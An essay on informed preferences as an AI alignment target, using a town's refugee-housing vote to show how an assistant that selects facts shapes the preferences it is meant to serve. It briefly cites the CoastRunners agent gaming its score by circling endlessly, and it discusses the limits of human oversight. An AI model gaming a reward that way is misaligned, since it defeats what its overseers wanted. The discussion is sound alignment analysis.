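# Informed preferences as a standard when an AI selects the information

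## What is an informed-preference standard, and how much do people now learn through AI?

An informed preference is what a person would want if she had the relevant facts and reasoned well, as opposed to what she wants now. An informed-preference standard is any rule that uses such preferences to determine what is good, or what an AI system should do. Philosophers have used these standards to define what makes a life go well, and some AI researchers have used them to define what a powerful AI should be faithful to. The standards are appealing because people often want something only because they are mistaken about it, and acting on the mistake doesn't help them.

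An AI system that is supposed to serve people's informed preferences also strongly influences those preferences if it supplies most of the facts behind them.

### A resident and two hundred refugees

Suppose a town council plans to house two hundred refugees in an empty barracks and asks residents whether it should go ahead. One resident reads about the plan every evening for a month. Everything she reads comes through her AI assistant, which finds the articles, puts them in order, shortens the long ones and answers her questions about them. Every statement she sees is true. She then writes to the council to oppose the plan, giving reasons and figures.

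Her answer is informed in one sense, because she knows more about the barracks, the school places and the cost than most of her neighbours do. But the standard also requires that she have the facts that matter to this choice. She is badly placed to know whether she has them, because she would need to see what the assistant left out, and she would feel equally sure of her answer whether or not it left out something important. Perhaps it left out nothing that would have changed her mind. Or perhaps a town forty miles away took in the same number of people three years ago, and one article about how that went would have changed her letter.

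None of this requires the assistant to lie, or its makers to care about refugees one way or the other. Curation means choosing which information people see, in what order, how prominently and in what words. An assistant that answers a large question in four paragraphs cannot avoid it, because it has to leave out most of what it could have said.

The wording of the council's question also matters, because it can elicit either a preference or a moral attitude. A preference is a ranking of options, such as wanting the barracks to stay empty rather than open. A moral attitude is a view about how people ought to act or what they owe one another, and people who hold one usually apply it to others as well as themselves. She may prefer an empty barracks, for the quiet, and still hold that the town ought to open it. She would then write one letter in answer to "what do you want?" and a different one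 in answer to "what should we do?" Both letters would depend on facts. What she thinks the town owes the refugees rests partly on what she believes they are fleeing and whether she believes they are dangerous. An informed-preference standard can therefore cover moral attitudes too, and the question of who chose the facts applies to them as well.

### What an AI could be faithful to

If the council uses its own AI to draft the plan and instructs it to act for the residents, should the AI go by their letters, their behaviour, or what they would have written if they had known more?

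Alignment, in AI research, is the work of making AI systems act in line with human goals or values, and an alignment target is whatever a given system is supposed to be faithful to. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, a philosophical paper from the AI company DeepMind, separates a technical question (how to build a system that reliably does what it ought to do) from a normative one (what it ought to do, and who decides). On the normative side he sets out six possible targets, mostly for the simple situation of one person and one AI agent:

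1. Instructions: the agent does what the person tells it to do.
2. Expressed intentions: the agent does what the person means it to do.
3. Revealed preferences: the agent does what the person's behaviour shows she prefers.
4. Informed preferences: the agent goes by, in Gabriel's wording, "what I would want it to do if I were rational and informed".
5. Interest or well-being: the agent does what is best for the person, objectively speaking.
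6. Values: the agent does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines that.

Instructions fail first, because an agent can follow them literally without doing what the person meant. Gabriel gives the example of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that. He also cites an AI agent trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which learned to score highly by going round in circles forever instead of finishing the race. The problem gets worse as the objective gets broader. Nobody can write down everything they care about, so the agent will pursue some proxy, and maximising even a nearly correct proxy can be disastrous.

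Intentions are a better standard than literal instructions, and Gabriel thinks researchers are right to work on closing the gap between what people say and what they mean. But a person can intend something because of a false belief, or intend harm. People also cannot form an intention about each step taken by a system that works much faster than they do.

An AI could also infer what people want from what they do, which a machine can at least observe. Economists have long worked with such revealed preferences, but Gabriel raises two objections to relying on them. The first is technical. Any stretch of behaviour fits many different goals, a problem that Ng and Russell named degeneracy in 2000. Suppose the resident's reading history shows that she opened every article on crime near refugee housing. She could equally well be frightened or suspect that the articles are exaggerated and want to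 check. The second objection is that behaviour reveals preferences only about choices people actually face. Emergencies and refugee plans are both rare. The resident has never faced a refugee plan before, so there may be no past behaviour that bears on it.

It is also unclear why behaviour should carry any authority. People choose things that harm them, out of ignorance or addiction, or because they discount the future too steeply. They also have preferences, some of them malicious, about how other people live, and automatically counting these preferences can deprive others of their freedom. People also adapt to deprivation. Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen on people who have had little all their lives and have reconciled themselves to it, so that they ask for less than they would otherwise want. An AI that served such preferences would help keep these people deprived.

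Under an informed-preference standard, the agent considers what a person would want if she were rational and informed. This removes the errors that come from missing facts and bad reasoning, and Gabriel grants that it may bring the agent closer to what people really want. He also names two problems. The first is that the agent has to apply a corrective filter to the preferences it observes, so it no longer works from observation alone. No one has seen the letter the resident would have written with all the relevant facts. The second comes from David Hume, who held that full information and good instrumental reasoning (picking effective means to one's ends) are compatible with any end, including cruel ones. A well-informed resident may still not want foreigners nearby. If so, that is her informed preference, and anyone who objects must object on other grounds.

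Gabriel also considers alternatives to informed preferences. He looks at stronger accounts of rationality, on which some ends are worthless however well informed the person is, but finds them too contested to build on. He then considers objective interests and values, and finally argues for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could each endorse on reflection. This is a reason for caution about relying on informed preferences alone. They still matter, though, because reflection also requires facts. A resident who endorses a fair principle for admitting refugees still has to know how it would affect her town.

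To apply the filter to the resident, the council's AI must have some view of which facts she lacks, which of those are relevant, and what she would conclude from them. Gabriel's wording doesn't specify how an agent would find this out. One way is elicitation, which means asking people what they prefer or watching them choose, often after informing them. For example, the AI could give the resident a briefing and then read her second letter. Another way is for the AI to work out what she would conclude without involving her.

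### When the AI works out the answer itself

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed the second way in his 2004 essay *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. In his first example, a person has to choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. She guesses box A, but the diamond is in box B. She decides to take A, though in an obvious sense she wants B, and Yudkowsky calls what she wants in that sense her "volition". A helper who knew where the diamond was and still handed her box A would be following her decision but not her volition.

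Yudkowsky's proposal extends this idea well beyond the choice between boxes. The AI would model what humanity would wish if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up farther together. The last condition lets people's wishes change through contact with one another as well as through facts. The extrapolation is "coherent" where these wishes agree, and the AI acts only there, holding back where they conflict. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to track how far the extrapolated wishes were from people's present ones. Sometimes a person would accept the result as soon as she heard it explained, as with the diamond. In other cases the distance is so great that she could hardly follow the explanation, and he treated that as a reason for care.

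Unlike Gabriel's fourth target, the proposal covers all of humanity and asks for moral growth as well as information. For the present question, the biggest difference is that, in practice, nobody has to be informed. The resident need not read anything or write to anyone, because the AI predicts what a better-informed version of her would say. The meaning of "if she knew more" then depends on what the AI counts as knowledge and how it expects knowledge to change her. This is harmless in the box case because anyone can open the boxes and check, but there is no similar way to check what letter she would have written after a better month of reading.

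Coherent extrapolated volition is still an idea about a machine much more capable than its users. The elicitation route requires only that people get their facts from an AI and that someone then uses their opinions as the standard. Surveys can count how many people get their facts from an AI.

### How many people are in the resident's position?

The largest recent source is the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), a survey in Argentina, Australia, Denmark, Finland, France, Japan, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States. The polling company YouGov questioned 18,921 people for the survey between 14 August and 28 September, according to ECO's *Só 8% das pessoas usam IA para notícias* (2026), a Portuguese press report. Felix Simon, one of the survey's three authors, gives the main results in *AI is becoming an information gateway* (2026).

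Some figures cover all nine countries and others cover six. Australia, Finland and Norway joined in 2026, so comparisons with earlier years leave them out.

| Finding | Share | Who it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Used generative AI in the past week | 51% | Six countries (Simon) |
| Used it to get information in the past week | 38%, up from 24% in 2025 and 11% in 2024 | Almost certainly the six, because of the comparison over time |
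| Used it for news in the past week | 9%, up from 6% and 3% | Six countries; 8% across all nine (ECO) |
| Saw AI answers or summaries in a search engine in the past week | 57% | Probably all nine; Simon says only "across countries" |
| Trusted the answers to factual questions | 75% | Nine countries, and only people who used AI for such questions |
| Use AI because its information is more reliable than other sources | 21% | Number of countries not stated |

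The three-quarters trust figure needs the most care, because only 18% of respondents in the six countries had used AI to answer factual questions that week. The two figures cover different sets of countries, but multiplying them suggests that about one adult in seven both asked AI a factual question and trusted the answer. Another Reuters Institute survey found less trust. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of the institute's annual Digital News Report, reports that 20% of all respondents trust news from AI chatbots. The share is 44% among people who use chatbots and 17% among people who don't. People who are more trusting may be more likely to use chatbots, or using chatbots may increase trust, and a single survey can't separate the two explanations.

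People's reasons for using AI are more informative than their level of trust in it. Simon reports that 64% chose faster and easier answers as a main reason, 56% chose the ability to go back and forth in ordinary language, and only 21% chose reliability. So most users picked AI because it was quick, not because they had compared the available sources and found it the best judge of what they need to know. The resident probably began her month of reading the same way, and a council would be assuming too much if it treated her letter as the result of a considered choice of sources.

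Search brings AI to people who never chose to use it. Someone who reads the AI summary at the top of a Google results page is reading what an AI selected, whether or not she thinks of herself as an AI user. Google withholds these summaries on some news queries, especially about breaking stories, and shows links to original reporting instead. More contextual searches can still bring up a summary, as the Reuters Institute found with British searches about the Iran war. If the same pattern held for the resident, a search for last night's council vote would lead her to a newspaper. A search for what usually happens to rents when a town takes in refugees, which is the kind of question that forms her preference, could well give her an AI's answer.

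For ordinary news, the premise is far from being met. In the Digital News Report, 10% of respondents use AI chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and 1% call them their main source. The growth came largely from parts of Asia, Africa, Latin America and Southern and Eastern Europe; Tobitt (2026), in *Publishing trends for 2026*, notes that use in the UK and the US did not change over the year. Among the most intensive news consumers, 18% use chatbots for news, compared with 7% of those who get news only once a day. The typical user therefore has plenty of other sources to compare with the AI's, unlike the resident.

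American surveys show that few adults get news from AI chatbots, though more use them to search for information. In August 2025, 9% of US adults got news from chatbots often or sometimes and 75% never did, according to Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT*. In December 2025, Pew asked 3,560 adults where they turn first for information about a breaking news event. Mediaite's *Overhyped?* reports that 36% named a preferred news organisation, 28% a search engine and 1% an AI chatbot. By June 2026, about four in ten adults used chatbots to search for information and 13% used them for news (Pew Research Center, 2026). Before the midterm elections that autumn, Pew Research Center's *The Briefing* put the share using chatbots for information about the election at only 8%. This figure may be the closest to the resident's case, since it concerns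 a public decision on which people have a say.

These numbers vary considerably with the wording of the question. Press Gazette's *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* reports that 21% of UK adults told the regulator Ofcom they had used AI to access news at any time in the past month, a figure that includes people who did so only once. The premise is closer to true in India, at least for people who search online. Business Today's *AI assistants close in on search engines* describes a YouGov survey of more than 950 such people in spring 2026, in which 57% had used an AI assistant in the past 30 days and 65% had used a search engine. Even there, only 27% of those who start searches with AI describe the assistant as their usual starting point.

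### Do people look past the answer?

The assistant's selection would have limited the resident less if she had opened the original articles and followed their links to others. Clicking through is fairly common among people who use chatbots for news, at least by their own account. In the Digital News Report, 4% of respondents across 27 markets say they always or often click through from an AI chatbot to the underlying news source, compared with 19% from search engines and 17% from social media. These are shares of all respondents, and only 9% use chatbots for news, so the rate among those users is about 44%. The Reuters Institute attributes the gap to the small number of users and warns that people may misremember or give a flattering answer.

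A fairer comparison would ask users of each tool the same question. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, describes a British study by the polling company Ipsos that did so. Of ChatGPT users, 26% said they would click at least one media link in a response, against 34% for a Google search with an AI summary on the page. The study also found that such a summary made people 18% less likely to click through. The study was launched by the Association of Online Publishers, whose members lose money when readers don't click. It also relies on what people say they would do. Still, an eight-point gap is much more believable than a fivefold one.

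People who do click through from a chatbot are more likely than users of search or social media to say they want to verify the news or learn more about its source, which is encouraging. Less encouragingly, the same chapter reports that a third of people who use chatbots for news ask the chatbot to assess how reliable a news source is. In the Indian survey, 44% of AI searchers use an assistant to verify information they found elsewhere. If the resident asks her assistant whether to believe an outside source, that source is of little use to her as a check on the assistant.

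The argument about informed preferences therefore assumes that AI is the main source of what people know. This is already partly true for search, more for background questions than for headlines, but not yet for news. Use is growing. In the six countries with earlier data, daily use of generative AI rose from 7% in 2024 to 16% and then 28%. ECO reports that the share of users who say they now turn to search engines less is 13 percentage points larger than the share who say they turn to them more. For news sites the gap is 3 points. But the problem already arises for the resident's letter if the facts behind it came through one assistant, even if her neighbours still read the paper.

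## What counts as full or adequate information?

How much would the resident have to know before her letter counted as informed? Philosophers have debated this mostly to explain what makes a life go well for the person living it, and they usually start from desires that rest on a mistake. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, describes a thirsty man who wants to drink from a glass but would stop wanting to if he learned that it held poison. Hardly anyone doubts that the informed desire is the better guide. He needed only one fact, but the theories that grew out of such cases usually require far more information.

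### From a perfect forecast to an adviser

Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian moral philosopher, considered defining a person's good as what she would desire if she had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what getting it would be like. The emotional part matters because the resident can know from a table that the barracks yard would be noisy until ten at night and still have no idea whether the noise would bother her. John Rawls took over the idea in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where a person's good depends on the plan of life she would choose with full awareness of the relevant facts and after careful thought. Rawls thought real people should keep deliberating only while the likely improvement in the plan is worth the time and effort.

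Richard Brandt worked out a much more detailed procedure in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He called it "cognitive psychotherapy", though it needs no therapist. As Sennett describes it in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, a person repeatedly confronts one of her desires with the relevant information, as vividly as possible and at a suitable moment. The procedure excludes all other influences, including anyone's prestige, evaluative language, reward, punishment and artificially induced moods such as relaxation. Brandt excluded these because each could bring in somebody's values along with the facts. He calls a desire rational if it survives the process or if the process would produce it, and irrational if it dies out.

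The resident's month of reading probably breaks these rules. An assistant that describes the council's plan as "generous" or "reckless" has used evaluative language. And if she believes its summaries partly because a famous company makes the assistant, prestige has influenced her.

Brandt also required a person to face only the information that is available. Velleman (1988), in a paper on Brandt's definition of "good", explains available information as the science of the person's own day together with whatever publicly accessible evidence supports. Adrian Piper notes in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* that Brandt distinguished two grades of rationality. A desire or action is objectively rational if it takes account of all the available relevant information, and subjectively rational if it takes account of what the person's own evidence supports. The resident's letter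 could easily be subjectively rational but not objectively rational because it misses one article in another town's newspaper.

Loeb objects that tying a person's good to the science of her day makes it depend on what scientists happen to have found out. On that view, a builder in 1900 who enjoyed working with asbestos would have had a perfectly rational desire to carry on. Brandt's defenders can answer that he wanted a test people could use, and nobody can use facts that nobody knows. That is a fair answer if the test is meant to guide the builder, but a poor one if it is meant to determine what was good for him.

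In 1986, Peter Railton returned to full information but changed the question put to the informed person. In the passage that Murphy (1999) quotes, someone's good is what he would want himself to want if he looked at his present situation "from a standpoint fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances" and made no errors of reasoning. The informed self is thus an adviser, who considers what the actual self should want given how little the actual self knows. If a resident's good were instead whatever her fully informed self wanted for herself, it would not include finding anything out, because someone who knew everything would have no use for a newspaper.

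Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that Railton's account is limited because advice has to reach the person it is for. The adviser can't reasonably want her to desire something that it would be irrational for her to desire. Whether the desire is irrational depends on how she could come to have it, and so on what information the adviser could reliably convey to her. Suppose the fully informed resident would want her actual self to support the refugee plan because of how things went in the town forty miles away. Her actual self can reasonably come to support it only if she learns what happened there in a form she has grounds to believe. If everything she reads comes through one assistant, then on Shemmer's reading the assistant's choices about what to show her limit what even a perfectly informed adviser could recommend.

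### Could anyone be fully informed?

David Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that no single standpoint can include everything a fully informed adviser would need to know, because some of it is knowledge of what a life is like from the inside. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Against utilitarianism*, reconstructs the argument by considering different ways she might learn about the possible lives. If she only hears about them, she may miss what only experience reveals. If she lives them one after another and remembers each, her memories change what the later ones are like. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, recalls his own example of first kisses: someone who has had many kisses can't find out what another would have been like as a first. She could instead forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. But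 she may have judged the same life differently at different points, and it is unclear how to turn those judgements into one correct verdict.

Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, begins with major life choices, such as between a religious life and a secular one, or between the arts and business. Whichever path someone chooses, she will come to value some of what the other offers less than she would have if she had taken it. She has to compare what the different people she might become would love and hate, and she has no neutral person to make the comparison for her.

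Defenders have mostly replied that the critics want too much precision. Gwern's survey includes Stephen Campbell, who has the adviser compare lives two at a time and accepts a ranking that is accurate but not exact, like a person's ranking of ice cream flavours. Gerald Beaulieu argues that a good enough memory would let one person appreciate quite different points of view. Anton Tupa doubts that the inside view is necessary, because he can't see how knowing what something is like is evaluative in any important sense. Gwern objects that Sobel assumes an adviser who never errs, and that any moral theory would fail by that standard, because one can always invent a case too hard for it to compute.

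These replies seem good enough for most decisions a town council makes. The resident is comparing her street with the barracks open and her street with it shut, not whole lives, and a visit to the other town would teach her most of what she needs to know. Her moral attitude is harder to inform. If the question is what the town owes the refugees, one of the relevant facts is what it is like to spend a second winter in a tent, and she can't learn that by visiting a town forty miles away.

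Loeb adds the more practical worry that learning enough would take lifetimes. Gwern answers that this limit applies to humans, not to a sufficiently powerful agent. That may be true, but such an agent would be answering on the resident's behalf, as in coherent extrapolated volition.

Velleman's objection arises even with a single fact, so it applies however much the adviser knows. People can represent the same fact in different ways, and each way can affect their desires differently. In a town of 12,000, two hundred refugees are one newcomer for every sixty residents, or four full coaches. Both descriptions are accurate, but a reader could easily feel calm about one and uneasy about the other. Brandt's demand for an ideally vivid presentation doesn't settle which to use, since a photograph of the coaches and a photograph of sixty residents greeting one family are equally vivid. A defender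 could require a desire to survive every accurate representation. That would be a good test for robust desires, but it would give no verdict on the others, possibly including the resident's.

### Why should she defer to her informed self?

Rosati also asks why, even if all this could be solved, the resident should care what her fully informed self thinks. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's paper, says she starts from the idea that a person's good has to connect with what she cares about. Learning everything would change anyone a great deal. The informed resident might have read so much about human misery that she no longer notices noise, and she might recommend the barracks for that reason. The actual resident could agree that this woman knows more and still regard her as a stranger with different tastes.

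A person can want to become someone who wants different things, and Rosati argues that full-information accounts handle such personal ideals badly because they identify the person with her present motives. Beaulieu (1997) replies that an ideal is itself one of the person's motives. If the resident wants to be more hospitable than she is, her informed self starts with that wish and will take it into account. Railton's account also protects her, because the informed self is supposed to say what the actual woman should want in her actual situation. Even if her informed self had stopped minding noise, it would still have to consider that she minds it.

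Sobel points out that people defer like this all the time. A visitor asks locals which restaurants are good, and it would be rather odd for her to reject their advice because the preferences she'd form from it were alien to her. This works well where the visitor can taste the food afterwards. Loeb is more pessimistic. He thinks people have two intuitions about this subject, one about what can motivate a person and one about what puts her in a position to know, and that no single theory satisfies both. These intuitions could conflict because each further fact improves the adviser's knowledge but may also make her less like the woman she is advising.

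### Why idealize at all?

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asked why theories that define a person's good by her desires should require those desires to be informed. It makes sense to check that a watch has a working battery before reading it, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct and the battery wouldn't matter. Enoch argued that these theories are in a similar position, since they hold that a person's desires make things good for her but insist on improving the desires first. If informed desires are better because they detect something that was already good, the desires aren't what makes it good. If they don't detect anything, the information requirement seems to have been added just to avoid embarrassing answers.

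Sobel's reply is the best available. A woman may desperately want to marry her high-school sweetheart even though she would be miserable with him. She wants the marriage as she falsely imagines it. Only a desire she forms with an accurate idea of the marriage is a desire for that marriage. As with the watch, there is an independent fact to get right, but this fact concerns only what the option is like, not whether it is good. Sobel compares this to a careful ice-cream tasting. The organisers can vary the order of the flavours and have people cleanse their palates between them without any idea of which flavour ought to win. He adds that someone rigging a theory to produce the answers she wanted would be unlikely to choose a test whose results are so hard to know.

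Enoch grants that his argument doesn't apply to philosophers who present informed desire as a replacement for a confused everyday notion of value. Sobel remarks that several of the best-known defenders of informed-desire accounts did this.

For a person's own good, Sobel's reply seems right. It also requires less information, because a person can have an accurate idea of her options while knowing far less than every fact. Sobel notes that Bernard Williams required only the absence of false beliefs, and David Lewis only accurate powers of imagination. The reply works less well for moral attitudes. Sobel (1998) observes in *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration* that well-informed people often care about things apart from their own well-being. For example, someone may prefer saving ten thousand acres of rain forest to a boost in her career. Sobel proposes letting each informed person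 decide which of her concerns others should promote for her sake. If the resident's concerns include the refugees, she would need a forecast of their lives as well as of her own street, and perhaps of their lives in the camps where they would otherwise stay. How far the forecast should extend is already partly a moral question.

Murphy instead drops the idealization. On his view a person's good depends on the desires she actually has, not those she would have if she were better informed. Donald Hubin, whom Sobel discusses, counts only intrinsic desires, meaning desires for things for their own sake. This restriction handles the apparent counterexample of the man with the poisoned glass. He wanted the liquid only to quench his thirst, so his belief about the glass needs correcting, but his intrinsic desires do not. Similarly, the resident may want a quiet street and a decent town, and want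 an empty barracks only because she thinks it would help with one of them.

This has appeal for anyone worried about curation, because basic aims like these probably shift less in a month of reading than opinions about a particular building do. But whether the plan would spoil the quiet, and whether refusing it would make the town less decent, are partly questions of fact, and her assistant supplies the facts. The letter could therefore depend on what the assistant showed her, even though her aims might be entirely her own.

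### Four readings of "informed"

In these debates, "informed" can refer to at least four different conditions, and an AI that selects the facts has a different kind of control under each.

| Reading | The resident's letter is informed if | What her assistant controls |
|---|---|---|
| All the facts | It is what she would write if she vividly understood everything that bears on the plan | Her distance from the standard, and any estimate of what she would write |
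| The facts available | It would survive all the relevant evidence that is available | The standard itself, so far as the assistant decides what is available |
| Enough facts | Nothing further she could learn would change it | When she stops reading, and her grounds for thinking she can |
| A fair procedure | She reached it through a process with fair rules for choosing and presenting facts | Whatever the rules leave to the assistant |

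If "informed" means having all the facts, any omission leaves her less than fully informed. Hiding the article doesn't change what she would write if she knew about the other town, so full information is the hardest standard for a curator to corrupt. But nobody can read the letter she would have written, and if the assistant estimates its contents, her protection depends on the assistant's judgement.

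Brandt's restriction to available information has a weakness that he had little reason to consider in 1979, because much depends on what "available" means. If it means whatever a determined person could find in public, as Brandt's wording suggests, the article counts even if the assistant never mentions it, because it is still in the other newspaper's archive. But if it means what the resident can realistically get hold of, the assistant decides what counts. An article that it never shows her is then excluded from the standard, and her letter passes the test partly because of that omission.

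The generous meaning also gets closer to the narrow one as more people rely on the same few systems. Evidence is publicly accessible in a useful sense only while someone can find it. If local reporters, council staff and academics who study refugee housing all search through similar assistants, an article that none of those assistants brings up is still public, but they are unlikely to find it. The science of the day would change too, since researchers choose what to study partly based on what they have read.

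Adequate information, meaning enough facts, sounds like a more modest standard than full information. Let S be the set of facts the resident has learned and P(S) the preference she has after learning them. S is adequate if P(S together with T) is the same as P(S) for every further set of facts T. She can meet this condition while knowing very little. For example, she doesn't need the traffic forecasts if no facts could make her want a motorway through her home.

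The difficulty is in the words "every further set". T includes the articles the resident's assistant didn't choose, so it isn't enough that nothing in the last fortnight of reading changes her mind. Testing the missing facts one at a time isn't enough either. Suppose she opposes the plan because of its cost, but the national government pays the full cost of refugee housing in any building with its own kitchen. Learning this wouldn't change her mind if she assumed the barracks had no kitchen. Nor would learning that it has one, if she had never heard of the payment. Learning both facts would remove her objection. A curator who checked each fact separately could find that neither made a difference and leave both out in good faith.

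On the fair-procedure reading, whether the resident is adequately informed depends on how she got her information rather than how much she knows. Courts do something like this when each side calls its own witnesses. The council could have supporters and opponents of the plan each choose half of the resident's reading, and treat her letter as informed if she read all of it. Brandt's ban on prestige and evaluative language is also a procedural rule, as is varying the order in Sobel's ice-cream tasting.

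A month of reading can be fair and still miss the article that would have changed her mind, if neither side found it. Enoch's question then applies to the procedure. Its rules may be good because they tend to bring out the facts, in which case full information is still the standard and the procedure is a way of approaching it. Or they may be good because people are entitled to hear from those they disagree with, in which case the procedure deserves some respect even when it leads to a mistake. Either way, the assistant has no control over rules that other people wrote, but it could have a lot of control over the result if both sides used it to search for their material.

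### Who decides which facts are relevant?

No definition of "informed" can require the resident to read everything, so somebody has to select what she reads. Suppose there are forty accurate articles about the plan and places like it, and she has time for six. There are 3,838,380 possible sets of six, and she could read each in 720 orders. Picking the articles that matter most is sensible, but it requires a view about what should count in the decision. A curator who puts articles about rents ahead of articles about what the refugees are fleeing has already taken such a view, when the resident was reading to form her own.

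Brandt's reply appears to need no such view. On his definition, a piece of information is relevant if being aware of it would affect the desire in question. Nobody has to decide whether rents are more important than safety, because relevance depends only on which facts would cause a change in her desire.

In the chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, Piper objects that this is circular. Information is relevant because it changes the desire, and if it is relevant it will change the desire, so no one can ever criticise a person for ignoring a relevant fact. Her example is a desire for alcoholic oblivion. If reading about his liver in a medical journal doesn't weaken the drinker's desire, then what he read was irrelevant and the desire is rational. Sennett makes the same objection and shows that Brandt knew about it. Brandt accepted that no information can dislodge some desires learned in childhood,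 and he was content to call them rational. A dislike of foreigners that someone picked up at the age of five could qualify. Sennett suggests calling such desires non-rational instead, which seems an improvement, though an informed-preference standard would then give no guidance on what to do with them.

Piper links the problem to a choice that resembles Enoch's. A desire might be rational because it survives exposure to the facts, or it might survive because the facts help the person recognise that it is rational. Brandt chose the first view to keep values out of the test. If he had chosen the second, he would have needed an independent account of which desires are rational, and could have used it to say which facts matter. The curator would then need that account too.

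Even if one accepts survival, the causal definition of relevance gives no stable answer when the order of presentation matters. Suppose the resident's attitude to the plan is measured from −1 (firmly against) to +1 (firmly for), and she starts at 0. Each fact she reads moves her halfway from her current position to the position where that fact alone would eventually put her. She reads two facts about the town forty miles away. The arrival of refugee children kept a school from closing, which alone would eventually put her at +1. Waiting times at the doctor's also grew longer, which alone would eventually put her at −1.

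| Order | After one fact | After both facts | If she never reads the school fact | If she never reads the doctor fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School, then doctor | +0.5 | −0.25, against | −0.5, against | +0.5, for |
| Doctor, then school | −0.5 | +0.25, for | −0.5, against | +0.5, for |

She ends up against the plan if she learns about the school first and for it if she learns about the doctor first, though she knows the same facts either way. A busy curator deciding which fact to leave out might count a fact as relevant only if omitting it would change which side she is on. By that test, only the doctor is relevant when the school comes first, and only the school is relevant when the doctor does. A curator who sincerely followed the rule "show her what would change her mind" could therefore justify dropping either fact, and would leave her more firmly on one side than if she had seen both.

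Repeating the two facts, as Brandt's procedure requires, doesn't settle the resident's preference in this model. Her attitude ends up alternating between +1/3 each time she reads about the school and −1/3 each time she reads about the doctor, so her preference depends on when she stops. Varying the order, as in the ice-cream tasting, reveals this problem but doesn't solve it. The tasters may well have a favourite flavour apart from the effects of toothpaste and sequence, but the resident's two results average exactly zero. Somebody would have to choose a rule for settling the matter, because the facts don't contain one.

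The halfway rule is invented, and real readers are less mechanical. Some hold on to their first impression, which would reverse the pattern. The resident could also write both facts down and weigh them together, which might largely remove the effect of order. Brandt wanted people to weigh information together like this, but he conceded that they can't fully do it. Piper quotes him on the "inability to get everything adequately, or even equally, before the mind" at once. If there were forty articles instead of two facts, the resident would have to ask someone, or her assistant, which ones to write down.

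## Where does the circle arise, and is it vicious?

Suppose the council's AI and the resident's assistant come from the same company and run on the same model. The model chooses what she reads about the barracks, and the council later uses the same model to work out what residents want once they know the facts. This arrangement contains three different circles, and they don't all cause the same problem.

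### Three circles

The definitional circle is about what the AI aims at. If the council tells its AI to follow whatever residents prefer after a briefing, and the AI writes the briefing, then the AI's choices help determine the preferences it is supposed to follow.

In the causal circle, the AI reads this month's letters, updates its estimate of what residents care about, and uses the estimate to choose next month's articles, which influence next month's letters. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, describe this process in online services that recommend songs and other content. Such a service infers what people like from what they do, but its recommendations change what they do, and new behaviour often leads to new preferences. Franklin and colleagues conclude that any attempt to build AI that satisfies human preferences is futile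 unless it acknowledges that AI can change those preferences.

The causal circle also makes the letters hard to interpret, because the AI can't tell from an anxious letter alone how much of the anxiety the resident started with and how much came from the articles. Franklin and colleagues cite a related formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann that an observer can't infer both a person's preferences and how rational she is from her behaviour without adding normative assumptions.

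The epistemic circle arises when the resident tries to check whether she can trust her assistant to give her a fair picture. She compares its answers with what she knows about refugees, rents and crime, but she learned most of that from the assistant.

Each circle can occur without the others. A music service can change the tastes it learns from without anyone relying on it for facts. An encyclopedia that an AI wrote once and never updates isn't influenced by its readers, but readers who know a subject only from that encyclopedia can't judge its account of that subject.

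Of the proposed standards for what an AI should be faithful to, revealed preferences are the most exposed to the causal circle. Informed preferences can involve all three circles if the AI learns them by briefing people. Under coherent extrapolated volition, the AI predicts what people would wish if they knew more. Nobody reads a briefing, so this avoids the causal circle at least until the AI acts. It also avoids the definitional circle, because it is defined by what people would wish with more knowledge, not by what they say after a briefing. However, people could hardly check the prediction without relying on the AI's own explanation of it, so the epistemic circle is especially hard to escape.

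### Humans as the source of information about human values

One common reply is that people have the last word on their own values, whatever an AI tells them. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues defended a version of this in a December 2024 post based on work at Google DeepMind. The post was about "amplified oversight", which means using AI to help people supervise AI systems that may be more capable than they are. For example, an AI assistant might point out flaws in another AI's output to a human rater. The researchers argued that humans will probably have to stay involved, partly because humans are "definitionally more accurate" than any AI on some questions about human values.

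A commenter objected that people give different answers in different contexts and sometimes disagree with their own answers on reflection. Bridgers and colleagues then restated the claim, saying that humans are "definitionally the source of information about human values", even if that information is hard to get from them. They meant that a value isn't a human value unless humans hold it. An AI's action isn't in line with human values if no human would endorse it, even under the best conditions.

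The restated claim seems true, but it doesn't break any of the circles. Even if the resident is the only source of information about what she values, her letter still depends on what she read. The phrase about the best conditions also makes the claim an informed-preference standard, and somebody has to supply those conditions. Bridgers and colleagues suggest deliberation, expert judgement and incentives for careful thought, as well as AI assistance to counter human biases and work out the consequences of people's values.

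They give the example of people writing a constitution for an AI. Carefully selected people answer a series of questions, the AI drafts a constitution from their answers, and they criticise the draft. The AI can push back on criticisms that seem inconsistent. This process gives people real power to reject what they dislike. But suppose one clause tells the AI to warn users about dangerous groups. Whether people approve of the clause will depend on which groups they believe are dangerous. If they got those beliefs from the AI, their approval is weak evidence of what they would endorse if they knew the facts.

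The commenter made much the same point, noting that people's conclusions are sensitive to "semi-arbitrary changes to e.g. their reading lists". The commenter suggested that an AI good enough at prediction could predict what a committee would decide without convening it. That would prevent the AI from influencing real members, but the AI would still have to choose what the imagined members read before they voted.

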